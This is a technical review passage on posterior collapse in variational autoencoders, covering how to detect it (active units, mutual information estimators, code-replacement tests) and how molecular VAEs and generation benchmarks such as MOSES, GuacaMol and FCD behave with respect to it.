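Lucas and colleagues showed that collapse can occur even when the encoder matches the true posterior exactly, and Li and colleagues call it "not merely an optimization failure". Several tests can show whether a particular model collapsed because of its objective or because of its training:

| Test | If collapse is optimal | If training is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Continue ordinary training from a good model that uses its code | The model tends to collapse | The model keeps using its code |
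| Compare the ELBOs of collapsed and uncollapsed models | The collapsed model is at least as good | An uncollapsed model is better |
| Change the start or the schedule but keep the final objective | Successful runs still collapse | Some runs avoid collapse |
| Replace the encoder with the exact posterior | The model still collapses | Collapse disappears if encoder lag was the cause |

Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, ran a version of the first test on MNIST. Their method averages over several codes per input to get a tighter bound on log p(x). They trained one model with this bound and another with the ELBO, then swapped the objectives and continued training. The models had 50 latent dimensions and treated pixels as independent given the code.

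| Training | Active units | Held-out loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO only | 19 | 86.76 |
| Tighter bound, then ELBO | 23 | 86.02 |
| ELBO, then tighter bound | 22 | 84.88 |
| Tighter bound only | 25 | 84.78 |

When the better model was trained further with the ELBO, it lost two active units and its log-likelihood fell by 1.24 nats, which is why Burda and colleagues attribute the inactive units mainly to the objective. But it still had four more active units than the model trained only with the ELBO, so the starting point seems to matter too. Longer training may explain part of that difference, because the second stage added 2,187 passes over the data to the original 3,280.

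Tests on text point more towards optimisation as the cause. Li, He and colleagues gave a VAE a new decoder and an encoder that they had already trained without the KL term, so only half of the model had a good start. It collapsed as soon as training on the full ELBO began. When they raised the KL weight gradually instead, the model kept a KL term of 1.0 nats and reached a negative ELBO of 100.7, better than the collapsed model's 101.3. The models trained by He and colleagues also kept using their codes after the extra encoder updates had stopped, which is closer to a test of a complete model.

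The schedule for raising the KL weight can by itself determine whether a model collapses. On the Yahoo dataset, He and colleagues found full collapse when the weight rose to 1 over 30,000 updates, but a KL term of 4.3 nats when it rose over 100,000. Lucas and colleagues report that models typically collapse again once training returns to the full KL weight. These findings are compatible because a slow schedule can prevent collapse only if a good uncollapsed solution exists. A text model may have one, but if the decoder's noise variance is fixed above the threshold for collapse, the optimum is collapsed under any schedule.

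For text, missing the better solution seems to make only a small difference to prior samples. He and colleagues' best uncollapsed models had a held-out loss about 2 nats per text lower than collapsed models trained with the same rising KL weight (326.7 versus 328.6 on Yahoo, and 355.9 versus 357.9 on Yelp). Likelihood is only indirect evidence about samples, but the collapsed decoders clearly fit the texts nearly as well as the better models did. In Dai and colleagues' two-point example, the collapsed decoder did not condition on earlier tokens, and its samples lost the structure of the data entirely.

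## How collapse is detected

In a working VAE, the code depends on the input, and the decoder's output depends on the code. Statistics of the code measure the first dependence. Reconstruction and code-replacement tests also involve the decoder. Sample statistics, which compare prior samples with the training data, are the weakest evidence of collapse because they use neither the encoder nor any particular code.

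### Statistics of the code

The easiest check is the average KL term of each latent dimension, which training already computes. A dimension can have an average near zero and still matter for a few inputs. For example, a dimension that contributes 3 nats for one molecule in 300 and nothing for the rest averages 0.01 nats. It would also count as collapsed under the definition by Lucas and colleagues with δ at 0.01, because its KL term exceeds the tolerance for fewer than 1% of inputs.

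A large KL term may come from mismatch with the prior, not from information in the code. The active-units rule of Burda and colleagues avoids this problem by measuring how much the encoder's mean varies across the data. It counts dimension i as active if

$$A_i = \mathrm{Var}_x[\mu_i(x)] > 0.01.$$

The threshold is a convention, and Clapham and colleagues cite a paper that uses 0.02 instead. The rule also doesn't account for the noise in the codes. With σ = 1, a dimension exactly at the threshold carries at most ½ ln(1.01), or 0.005 nats. With σ = 0.01 and normally distributed means, a dimension with the same variance carries 2.3 nats. Ordinary training discourages such a dimension because its KL term would be 4.1 nats, but a model with a very low KL weight might contain one.

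An encoder can also send information through σ alone. If every mean is 0 but σ is 0.1 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half, the code carries roughly 0.4 nats of information about which half an input belongs to, but the dimension still counts as inactive.

Mutual information covers all these cases in principle, but it has to be estimated. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, use a common estimator. They draw S codes for each of N items and compare each code's density under its own item with its average density under all the items:

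$$\hat I(x;z) = \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \ln \frac{q(z_{is}|x_i)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} q(z_{is}|x_j)}.$$

The average in the denominator includes the item's own density, so the ratio cannot exceed N, the number of items, and the estimate cannot exceed ln N. One text VAE scored 5.545 nats on 256 sentences, which is the maximum, ln 256. Its codes distinguished all the sentences, but the estimate cannot show how much more information they contained.

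Figures from different estimators are therefore hard to compare. In *λ-VAE*, Demisse sums ½ ln(1 + S/σ²) over dimensions, where S is the variance of the encoder's means, and obtains 628 nats for an ordinary VAE on CIFAR-10. The sampling estimator could return at most 9.2 nats on that dataset's 10,000 test images.

### How far the criteria agree

Clapham and colleagues tried to unify these criteria in May 2026, using the entropy of the encoder's means. They consider how well someone could predict the mean μᵢ of a random input, measured by average log loss. A prediction fixed at the standard Gaussian prior has a loss that depends on E[μᵢ²], the part of the KL term that comes from the means. A Gaussian with the best mean and variance has a loss that depends on Var(μᵢ), the quantity in the active-units rule. A free choice of distribution brings the loss down to the entropy h(μᵢ). More freedom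 can only lower the loss, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[\mu_i^2] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(2\pi e\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_i)\big) \;\ge\; h(\mu_i).$$

A small variance forces a low entropy, but the reverse does not hold. If the means form two very narrow groups at −1 and 1, their entropy is low although their variance is 1. An entropy threshold could count this dimension as collapsed even though it separates two kinds of input.

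To see whether such cases matter in practice, the group trained 180 image models of four types, using three datasets, five settings of the penalty on the codes and three random seeds for each type. The entropy method relies on a gap in each model between a cluster of dimensions with entropy near zero and the rest. If there is no gap, the method gives no result.

| Model type | Penalty on the codes | Runs with a gap |
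|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | KL term with an adjustable weight | 22 of 45 |
| Identifiable VAE | KL term with a prior that depends on extra information, such as a class label | 39 of 45 |
| Least-volume autoencoder | Penalty on the volume that the codes occupy | 35 of 45 |
| L2 autoencoder | Penalty on the size of the codes | 0 of 45 |

The entropy criterion and the active-units rule disagreed on 52 of the about 5,900 latent dimensions (less than 1%) in the 96 runs with a gap. Most of the disagreements came from the least-volume autoencoders, which have no prior to fix the scale of their codes.

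The agreement arose because the gap was 1,000 to 10,000 times as wide as the standard deviation of the estimator's noise, so almost any threshold inside it would give the same answer. The result supports the 0.01 rule for models whose dimensions fall into two clear groups, but not for the 84 runs without a gap, where the count of active units may depend heavily on the threshold. All the models were convolutional networks for images, so the result also may not apply to text or molecules.

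### What collapsed dimensions still contain

Clapham and colleagues then trained classifiers to identify an image's class from the encoder's means. They first rescaled every dimension to the same variance, so tiny differences in a collapsed dimension counted as much as large ones in an active dimension. As a control, they replaced the collapsed dimensions with random noise. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, and dSprites, a set of simple shapes.

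| Model and data | Active dimensions only | With collapsed dimensions | With noise instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable VAE, smallNORB | 63.8% | 96.7% | 61.2% |
| Identifiable VAE, dSprites | 43.1% | 80.1% | 42.0% |
| β-VAE, smallNORB | 54.1% | 60.5% | 53.4% |
| β-VAE, dSprites | 44.1% | 50.4% | 44.3% |

The identifiable VAE's encoder receives the class label as an input, which explains the large gains. But its collapsed dimensions also helped to predict properties unrelated to the label, raising the accuracy for a shape's size on dSprites from 41.0% to 51.2%.

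Even without a label input, having more latent dimensions than the data require can be enough to leave traces of the input in the collapsed ones. The group trained a β-VAE with 128 latent dimensions on dSprites, and 118 of them collapsed. A classifier given only those 118, without rescaling, identified the shape 53.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance.

When the classifiers received sampled codes, as the decoder does, their accuracy on the collapsed dimensions fell to chance. The traces matter more to people who feed the encoder's means to another model. Those people could lose useful information by deleting the collapsed dimensions, or keep information they thought the encoder had removed.

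### Reconstruction accuracy

Code statistics leave out the decoder, whereas reconstruction tests both networks together. If x̂ is the reconstruction of x and each string has T tokens, the two usual scores over N items are

$$\text{exact match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat x_i = x_i], \qquad \text{token accuracy} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\hat x_{i,t} = x_{i,t}].$$

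Here **1** equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Either score can be high in a collapsed model. The table shows what a fully collapsed autoregressive decoder would score on the earlier ten-bit strings (all 0s or all 1s) if it always chose the most likely token.

| Training strings | Token accuracy, teacher forcing | Token accuracy, free-running | Exact match, free-running |
|---|---|---|---|
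| 50% all 1s | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% all 1s | 99% | 90% | 90% |

If every input is ten identical bits, a decoder that ignores the latent code is uncertain only about the first bit under teacher forcing, because it can copy each later bit from the true bit before it. In free-running decoding, the same decoder outputs ten 1s for every input and is right whenever the input is all 1s. A fair baseline for reconstruction accuracy is the score the same decoder gets with latent codes from other items. For long molecular strings, this baseline is close to zero for exact match but can be high for token accuracy, because some tokens are very common.

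Low accuracy is ambiguous too. An exact-match score counts a long string with one wrong token as a failure. It also counts a different SMILES string for the same molecule as a failure, unless both strings are in standard form. A code may also record general features and leave out details. For example, a model by Alemi and colleagues reproduced the right digit with different strokes. It would score close to zero on exact match, although it had not collapsed.

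Another common check compares two losses, which differ only in the earlier tokens that the decoder receives:

$$L_{\text{forced}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln p(x_t|x_{<t}, z), \qquad L_{\text{free}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln p(x_t|\hat x_{<t}, z).$$

Here x_{<t} denotes the true earlier tokens, and x̂_{<t} denotes the earlier tokens the decoder generated. A low forced loss with a high free loss means that the decoder relies heavily on true earlier tokens. This is consistent with collapse but does not establish it, because the free loss can be high even when the code is informative. For example, if the decoder inserts one extra token near the start, every later token is shifted by one position, which raises the free loss.

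### Replacing the code

A more direct test keeps the item and changes only the code. It measures how much log-likelihood an item x loses when the decoder receives the code of another random item x′:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(x|z) - \ln p(x|z')\big], \qquad z \sim q(z|x), \quad z' \sim q(z|x').$$

Δ is positive only if different items have different codes and the decoder's response to those codes favours the right item. If the encoder has collapsed or the decoder does not use the code, Δ is zero. In that case, comparing the decoder's outputs for several codes drawn from the prior can show whether its output depends on the code at all. Averaging Δ over many pairs is important because two similar items may have nearly interchangeable codes.

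Replacing the code with a vector of zeros is simpler but less reliable. In 196 dimensions, draws from a standard Gaussian lie about 14 units from the origin, so the decoder has almost never received a code near zero. Its output may get worse only because the code is unfamiliar. The test can also miss a decoder that would respond strongly to other codes. If the encoder has collapsed and the original code was its mean, that code was already zero, so the replacement changes nothing.

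Karlov and Kravatskiy measured how strongly the decoder responds to the code in a text VAE with a 16-dimensional code, trained on Penn Treebank sentences. They gave the decoder another sentence's code while keeping the true earlier words and the random noise the same. Their sensitivity score is the divergence between the old and new word probabilities, averaged over both directions and all tokens. They compared three penalties on the codes, including one with free bits, which stops penalising a dimension when its average KL term falls below a set level, here 0.5 nats.

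| Penalty | Mutual information (nats) | Decoder sensitivity (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| KL weight 0.01 | 5.545 | 2.087 |
| KL weight 1 | 0.327 | 0.021 |
| KL weight 1 with free bits | 3.934 | 0.599 |

The reconstruction loss, computed with the true earlier words as input, fell during training under all three penalties, so it did not reveal that the second model was hardly using its code. Mutual information and sensitivity rank the models in the same order but show different gaps between them. The model trained with free bits had 71% of the first model's mutual information but only 29% of its sensitivity. The first model's mutual information was at the estimator's ceiling, so the true gap in mutual information may be wider.

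The sensitivity score also has limits. It measures how much the predictions change but not whether the right code improves them, which Δ does measure. Averaging over tokens under teacher forcing can also make an important response look small. Suppose a decoder for ten equal bits takes the first bit from the code with 99% confidence and copies it for the other nine. With teacher forcing, switching from an all-1 code to an all-0 code changes the prediction for the first bit by 4.5 nats and leaves the other predictions unchanged, so the score is 0.45 nats per token. In free-running decoding, the same switch nearly always changes all ten bits.

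Repeating these measurements throughout training takes time, so Karlov and Kravatskiy tested whether the shape of the loss curve could indicate when to make them. They raised and lowered the KL weight in cycles, which produced 41 losses and recoveries of sentence information. With six extra checks per run, checks triggered by the loss curve confirmed 18 of these events, while evenly spaced checks confirmed 12. With twelve extra checks, the triggered checks confirmed 28 and the evenly spaced ones 38. The loss curve is therefore a useful trigger only when very few direct checks are possible.

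### Similar likelihoods, different use of the code

A good likelihood is not evidence that the decoder uses the code either. Demisse trained two VAEs on CIFAR-10 photographs, an ordinary one and one that used the λ-VAE method, which reduces the noise in the codes that the decoder receives. Both had the same type of PixelCNN decoder, which predicts each pixel from the code and the earlier pixels.

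| Measure | Ordinary VAE | λ-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per dimension (lower is better) | 3.518 | 3.494 |
| Active units, out of 512 | 134 | 512 |
| Decoder's use of the code | 12.1 | 75.0 |

Bits per dimension is the negative ELBO in bits divided by the number of colour values in an image, which is 3,072 here. By this measure the models are almost equal, but the decoder's use of the code differs 6.2-fold. Demisse calculates that use from the slope of the log-likelihood along each latent dimension:

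$$\sum_i \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(x|z)}{\partial z_i}\right)^2\right]}.$$

*λ-VAE* gives this figure in nats, although it is a sum of slopes rather than an amount of information. Doubling every code and having the decoder halve it before use would halve the figure without changing the images. A steep slope also does not mean that the response improves the reconstruction. The reconstructions are better evidence of that. In free-running decoding, both greedy and sampled, the λ-VAE's images kept details of the input that the ordinary VAE's images lost.

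The likelihoods are also less equal than they look. A difference of 0.024 bits per dimension is 74 bits per image, because the measure divides any contribution from the code by 3,072. In addition, the λ-VAE's decoder receives noise of size σ^λ, but its training objective calculates the KL term from the larger σ. With σ = 0.5 and λ = 2, the noise is 0.25, and the variance part of the KL term is 0.32 nats, whereas a true ELBO would include 0.92. If the reported figure uses the same formula, it makes the λ-VAE look better than it is. The broader point does not depend on this pair, since Alemi and colleagues found nearly equal ELBOs in models with very different KL terms.

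### Sample statistics

Papers on molecule generators mostly report statistics of prior samples. *Molecular Sets (MOSES)*, one of the two main benchmarks, calculates them from 30,000 generated molecules. *Language models can learn complex molecular distributions* defines the three most common ones as ratios:

- Validity is the share of generated outputs that describe a possible molecule.
- Uniqueness is the share of valid molecules that remain after removing duplicates.
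- Novelty is the share of the distinct molecules that do not appear in the training data.

Uniqueness tends to fall as the sample grows, because repeats become more likely. In MOSES, a model that predicts each character from the few before it generated 97% unique molecules in a sample of 1,000 but 92% in a sample of 10,000.

None of the three ratios measures whether the samples resemble the training data. The other main benchmark, by Brown, Fiscato and colleagues (2018), in *GuacaMol*, therefore adds two comparisons. The first uses chemical descriptors, such as how readily a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water. It calculates the KL divergence from the descriptor's distribution P in the training data to its distribution Q in the samples:

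$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

If each descriptor has the right distribution but the samples combine them wrongly, separate comparisons of this kind can miss the error.

The second comparison is the Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD), which Preuer, Renz and colleagues (2018), in *Fréchet ChemNet Distance*, introduced. ChemNet is a neural network that predicts the results of about 6,000 biological tests. Preuer and colleagues run both sets of molecules through it and record the activity of one of its last layers. If m and C are the mean and covariance of this activity for the generated molecules, and m_w and C_w are those for real molecules, the distance is

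$$\mathrm{FCD} = \lVert m - m_w\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\big).$$

The group tested the FCD on sets of real molecules with deliberate biases. To imitate mode collapse, they took 5,000 molecules from a single cluster of similar ones. Another set contained only molecules active against one protein. The FCD rose clearly for every biased set, while average properties such as drug-likeness each missed some of the biases.

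The FCD compares only means and covariances, so distributions that differ in other ways can have a distance of zero. It also depends on sample size. Random real molecules had an FCD of 4.41 in samples of 500 and 0.42 in samples of 5,000, although they came from the right distribution both times.

### What trivial generators score

Some of these statistics are very easy to score well on. Preuer and colleagues point out that a program could reach perfect validity by printing simple molecules such as `CC` and `CCC`. That program would fail on uniqueness, but a slightly more complex one can do well on all the statistics.

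In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) built a molecule generator called AddCarbon. It picks a training molecule, inserts one carbon atom at a random place in the SMILES string, and keeps the result if it is valid and new. For example, acetic acid, `CC(=O)O`, could become propionic acid, `CCC(=O)O`. The table compares AddCarbon's scores with GuacaMol's results for other generators. The AddCarbon scores come from a summary of the work, *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*. GuacaMol converts the last two measures to scores where higher is better.

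| Generator | Validity | Uniqueness | Novelty | Descriptor KL score | FCD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random training molecules | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| AddCarbon | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.871 |
| Language model for SMILES | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.991 | 0.913 |
| VAE for SMILES | 0.870 | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.863 |
| Tree search over graphs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.522 | 0.015 |

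AddCarbon equals or beats the VAE in every column, although it has learned nothing. Its validity and novelty are perfect because it filters out molecules that are invalid or not novel. Its other scores are high because adding one carbon changes most molecules only slightly, and these near-copies still count as novel because the novelty metric excludes only exact copies.

The tree search, by contrast, has almost perfect validity, uniqueness and novelty scores, but its molecules look little like the training data. *Efficient learning of non-autoregressive graph variational autoencoders for molecular graph generation* describes a VAE with a similar pattern. High scores on all three measures are therefore weak evidence that a generator has learned the training distribution.

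Renz and colleagues also recommend reporting the likelihood of held-out molecules. This would detect a generator that only edits its training set, but not posterior collapse, for the same reason that bits per dimension did not detect it in the PixelCNN pair.

### Why prior samples cannot show that the code is used

In the earlier example with two clusters, two models generated the same samples, but only one used its code. The same is possible for any VAE that generates strings, because an autoregressive decoder can in principle match any distribution over strings without a code. So for every such VAE that uses its code, a collapsed model with the same p(x) is possible. Any statistic of the samples has the same distribution for both models, so collecting more samples does not help tell them apart.

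Benchmark scores like those in MOSES and GuacaMol cannot show whether a VAE's decoder uses its latent code. In MOSES, a character-level language model with no latent code produced 97.5% valid molecules, and a VAE produced 97.7%. In samples of 10,000, uniqueness was 99.9% for the language model and 99.8% for the VAE. In GuacaMol, the language model came closer to the training data than the VAE did.

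Samples are more informative when the decoder's structure or the decoding method is known. If a factorised decoder outputs many all-0 and all-1 strings and hardly any mixed ones, it must be using its latent code. Any decoder that produces varied samples under greedy decoding must also be using its latent code.

Recording which code produced each sample also helps. If a decoder uses the code, repeated samples from one code resemble each other more than samples from different codes do. A related test compares samples decoded from the codes of encoded items with samples decoded from prior codes. In *Generating 3D molecules conditional on receptor binding sites with deep generative models*, 77.7% of the molecules from encoded items were unique, against 99.9% of those from prior codes. If the two sets differed only in the source of their codes, a fully collapsed model could not produce this gap.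 The gap shows that the decoder responds to the code, but not that codes identify their inputs, because an encoder that shifted every input's code by the same amount could also cause a gap.

Applying sample statistics to reconstructions does not solve the problem, because these statistics ignore which output belongs to which input. *Instruction-Based Molecular Graph Generation with Unified Text-Graph Diffusion Model* (2024) gives the example of a model that returns helium when asked for ethanol and ethanol when asked for helium, yet has an FCD of zero. Similarly, a VAE could reconstruct every molecule incorrectly and still have an FCD of zero if its outputs, taken as a set, matched the inputs.

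### Combining the tests

Reconstructions and sample statistics are more useful together than separately. In the table below, reconstructions are good if free-running outputs match their inputs far better than outputs decoded from other items' codes do. Samples are good if, with tokens sampled rather than decoded greedily, they are valid and close to the training data in their descriptors and FCD. Each diagnosis is only the most likely one, so the last column gives a test that could confirm it or rule it out.

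| Reconstructions | Prior samples | Likely diagnosis | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The decoder uses the code, and codes from the prior resemble those of training items | Search the samples for copies and near-copies of training items |
| Good | Bad | Prior mismatch | Fit a flexible distribution to the training items' codes and decode draws from it. Better samples support the diagnosis |
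| Bad | Good | Posterior collapse with an autoregressive decoder, or a code that records only general features | Give the decoder other items' codes and measure Δ. A value near zero points to collapse |
| Bad | Bad | Posterior collapse with a factorised decoder, or networks that have not learned the data | Check the KL term, then retrain without it. If reconstructions become good, the networks are capable and collapse is more likely |

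## Molecules as strings, graphs and three-dimensional structures

Molecules are a good test of the claim that collapse makes samples uninformative, because software can check whether a reconstruction is exact and whether a sample is chemically possible. Most molecular VAEs build their outputs step by step, with each choice depending on earlier ones, so a collapsed model should still generate realistic molecules if it has learned the data well and draws each choice from its predicted distribution. Published results mostly fit this expectation, although few papers measure both how much the model uses the latent code and how closely its samples match the training data.

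### Reduced noise in early SMILES models

Three early VAEs for SMILES avoided collapse by reducing the noise ε, which probably damaged their samples. The first, by Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues, generates a SMILES string one character at a time. GVAE generates a sequence of grammar rules instead, and SD-VAE adds rules about chemical meaning. Yan and colleagues report that the public code for all three reduces the standard deviation of ε from 1 to 0.01, and that all three models collapse when it is 1.

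If the KL term ignores the reduction in sampling noise and still uses the encoder's σ, an encoder with σ = 1 keeps the KL term low even though the decoder receives almost no noise. With means that vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, each dimension adds only 0.005 nats to the average KL term but carries about ½ ln(1 + 0.1²/0.01²), or 2.3 nats, of information.

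The same trick creates prior mismatch, because the codes of training molecules would all lie close to zero, while codes drawn from the prior are typically about 1 away from zero in every dimension.

### An ordinary SMILES VAE that collapses

Yan and colleagues kept the noise at full strength in their own model, which had a 56-dimensional code and an autoregressive decoder. They trained it on ZINC 250K, a set of about 250,000 drug-like molecules. To measure reconstruction accuracy, they encoded each test molecule ten times and decoded each code ten times, counting only exact copies of the SMILES string. To measure validity, they sampled 1,000 codes from the prior and decoded each one 100 times.

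The model reconstructed well at first. As the KL weight rose to its usual value of 1, the KL term fell quickly and the reconstruction loss began to rise. The mutual information ended at 0.65 nats, which is about enough to sort molecules into two equal groups. In a second run, the weight rose only to 0.1, and the model kept using its latent code. The table compares both runs with published figures for the early models.

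| Model | Reconstruction accuracy | Valid prior samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues | 44.6% | 0.7% |
| GVAE | 53.7% | 7.2% |
| SD-VAE | 76.2% | 43.5% |
| Yan and colleagues, KL weight 1 | Close to 0% | Almost 100% |
| Yan and colleagues, KL weight 0.1 | 92.7% | 90.7% |

The early models reconstruct molecules fairly well but generate many invalid samples, which is the usual pattern of prior mismatch. Reduced noise cannot fully explain this, because validity differs widely between three models that share it. The ordinary VAE, by contrast, reconstructs almost no molecules correctly but generates almost no invalid samples.

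Yan and colleagues estimate the mutual information at a KL weight of 0.1 as about 4.8 nats, but the true value must be higher, because reproducing 92.7% of just 1,000 equally likely molecules takes at least 6.1 nats. A ceiling in the estimator would explain the low figure. For example, with batches of 128 molecules, the sampling estimate described earlier cannot exceed ln 128, or 4.85 nats.

The collapsed model's near-perfect validity shows that its decoder had learned the rules of SMILES, but not that its samples matched ZINC. If the decoder chose its tokens greedily, the score would reflect the validity of little more than a single molecule. Comparing descriptors or Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD) could have settled whether the samples matched, but the group compared only validity and reconstruction.

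The closest available evidence on how well a collapsed VAE can generate molecules comes from a character-level language model, which has no latent code. *STAR-VAE* (Kwon, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) lists the language model's FCD on the MOSES benchmark as 0.07, compared with 0.10 for a VAE. A lower FCD means a closer match to real molecules. A well-trained collapsed VAE with an autoregressive decoder could in principle do about as well as the language model.

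### Teacher forcing and the reconstruction loss

Yan and colleagues attribute the collapse to teacher forcing. The same model's reconstruction loss fell to about 1 when the decoder received the true earlier tokens, but stayed at 7.5 or more when the decoder received its own predictions. They conclude that training underestimates the reconstruction loss, which leaves the KL term too strong. They chose a KL weight of 0.1 because it is close to the ratio of the two losses.

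The measurement shows how much the decoder depends on true earlier tokens, but the conclusion does not follow. The free-running loss is not part of the ELBO, and teacher forcing calculates the ELBO's reconstruction term correctly because the autoregressive formula conditions each token on the true tokens before it.

The lower KL weight has a simpler explanation. At a weight of 0.1, a nat of KL is worthwhile if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 0.1 nats, instead of the 1 nat required at the standard weight of 1. This would keep the code in use whether or not teacher forcing had caused the collapse.

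### MolMIM

In *Improving Small Molecule Generation Using Mutual Information Machine*, Reidenbach, Livne and colleagues (2022) describe a collapsed model as one that "performs well as a sampler, but allows little control". They designed MolMIM, an autoencoder for SMILES, to avoid collapse, and trained it on 723 million molecules.

An ordinary VAE encoder can remove information from a code by raising σ towards 1. MolMIM's training instead draws σ at random between 0 and 1 and passes it to the encoder, so the encoder can't raise it. The objective still pulls the means towards zero, but only weakly. Moving one mean from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.0025 nats to the loss, and when σ is small, the decoder can easily detect the shift.

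The group compared MolMIM with MolVAE, a VAE built from nearly identical networks. They encoded 20,000 test molecules, added noise to the codes and decoded ten molecules from each.

| Model | Validity | Uniqueness | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolVAE | 95.7% | 100% | 98.1% |
| MolMIM | 98.7% | 100% | 95.5% |

These statistics hardly separate the two models. They also do not describe prior samples, because every code started from a real molecule.

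The paper gives no KL terms or mutual information, but other details show how the models use their codes. Reidenbach and colleagues decoded greedily, so variety among the outputs of either model must come from the codes. MolVAE had therefore not fully collapsed. However, it was the only model compared that sometimes failed to return the input molecule when no noise was added. Reidenbach and colleagues link this to posterior collapse, but partial loss of information is a better description because the decoder clearly responded to the code.

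Interpolating between molecules supports the same conclusion. For each of 1,000 pairs of molecules, the group decoded ten evenly spaced points between the two codes and measured how similar the results were to the starting molecule. MolMIM's outputs stayed almost identical to it for the first two steps, then changed quickly. MolVAE's outputs were less similar from the first step and changed gradually after that. Neither model's outputs could change this way along the path if its decoder ignored the code.

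### STAR-VAE

Kwon and colleagues trained STAR-VAE on 79 million molecules written in SELFIES. The model has a large autoregressive decoder, and its KL weight rose to 1 within the first 10,000 training steps and stayed there. Text VAEs often collapse under these conditions. The revised version of the paper reports many sample statistics but no KL terms, active units or reconstruction accuracy. The model's 100% validity is weak evidence against collapse, because any SELFIES string decodes to a valid molecule.

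Two results nevertheless show that the decoder responds to the code. The first compares samples decoded from codes drawn from the prior with samples decoded from the codes of MOSES training molecules, using the same rule for choosing tokens. The FCD to the MOSES test set was 14.1 for the prior codes and 2.0 for the training molecules' codes. A fully collapsed model would give the same score for both, apart from sampling noise.

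The second result comes from a fine-tuned version whose decoder received no property label. The group greedily decoded codes sampled from the prior and found about 2,360 different scaffolds among 9,000 molecules. (A scaffold is what remains of a molecule after its side chains are removed.) Greedy decoding adds no randomness, so this variety must have come from the codes.

The FCD of 14.1 is not a fair measure of how well the prior samples match their training data. The model learned from PubChem, a much broader collection than MOSES, so even perfect samples would differ from the MOSES test set. A smaller STAR-VAE trained on MOSES itself gives a better comparison:

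| Model trained on MOSES | Source of the codes | FCD |
|---|---|---|
| Character-level language model | No code | 0.07 |
| Original MOSES VAE | Prior | 0.10 |
| Small STAR-VAE | Training molecules | 6.6 |
| Small STAR-VAE | Prior | 9.1 |

The small STAR-VAE responds to its code, but its samples match the training data much less closely than samples from a model without a code. Prior mismatch probably explains why the score is 9.1 with codes from the prior and 6.6 with codes from real molecules, because only the source of the codes changed. It cannot explain why the score is still 6.6 with codes from real molecules. The rule for choosing tokens may contribute, since it made unlikely tokens somewhat more probable and then excluded all but the 20 most likely.

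### Graphs built from fragments

Some VAEs generate the molecular graph directly, which rules out errors such as unmatched parentheses. Yan and colleagues mention graphs as a way to reduce posterior collapse. But a graph decoder that adds pieces one at a time is also autoregressive, so it can learn to rely on the partial graph instead of the code.

In *Are VAEs Bad at Reconstructing Molecular Graphs?*, Muenkler, Misztela and colleagues (2023) compared three VAEs that assemble molecules from fragments such as rings. They tested JT-VAE, HierVAE and MoLeR on the large and varied GuacaMol dataset. HierVAE has separate settings for drug-like molecules and polymers. With the drug-like settings, most training runs ended in posterior collapse, and the group could report only one successful run.

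The graph models reconstructed molecules poorly even without collapse. The best of them, HierVAE with the polymer settings, reproduced 66% of test molecules, while CDDD, an autoencoder for SMILES, reproduced about 95% of the same molecules.

The group then trained MoLeR with different KL weights. Its reconstruction accuracy fell steadily from 22% at a weight of zero to 0% at high weights. The FCD score and performance in searches for molecules with desired properties each had a single optimum at an intermediate weight. MoLeR's default weight of 0.02 loses much of the reconstruction accuracy but is close to the best weight for the other measures.

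Prior mismatch is a likely reason for the worse samples at low weights, where little keeps the codes close to the prior. At high weights, the molecules were of good quality but highly repetitive. Scores from quality filters kept improving as the weight rose, because the model covered less of the range of possible molecules.

The cause of this repetition depends on how MoLeR chooses each step. Greedy decoding could produce it even if the model has learned a varied distribution. If MoLeR samples its steps, the learned distribution itself is too narrow. The sweep of KL weights cannot distinguish between these explanations, so its support for the claim that collapse reduces diversity is limited to the decoding rule used.

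Reconstruction accuracy alone is a poor guide to the quality of prior samples, because the two can move in opposite directions during training. HierVAE with the polymer settings doubled its reconstruction accuracy in later epochs while its FCD score got worse. JT-VAE reached high accuracy early, when its KL weight was still small, then lost accuracy as its FCD score improved. Only MoLeR improved on both measures together.

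### Why graph reconstructions fail

Muenkler and colleagues tested whether collapse could explain the low reconstruction accuracy. The simplest evidence against it is that MoLeR still failed to reproduce 78% of its inputs when trained with a KL weight of zero, which puts no pressure on the encoder to match the prior.

The failed reconstructions also retained information about their inputs. The similarity score compares the small groups of atoms that two molecules contain. MoLeR's failed reconstructions had an average similarity of 35% to their inputs, and HierVAE's had 48%. By comparison, 99.7% of random pairs of molecules had a similarity below 35%. A fully collapsed model's outputs would be no closer to their inputs than random samples from the same model.

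The group also encoded each failed reconstruction and calculated how well an ideal decoder could tell its distribution over codes from that of the original molecule. The two distributions were over 97.5% distinguishable for 55% of MoLeR's pairs and 89% of HierVAE's, so the codes usually contained enough information to separate the right molecule from the wrong one.

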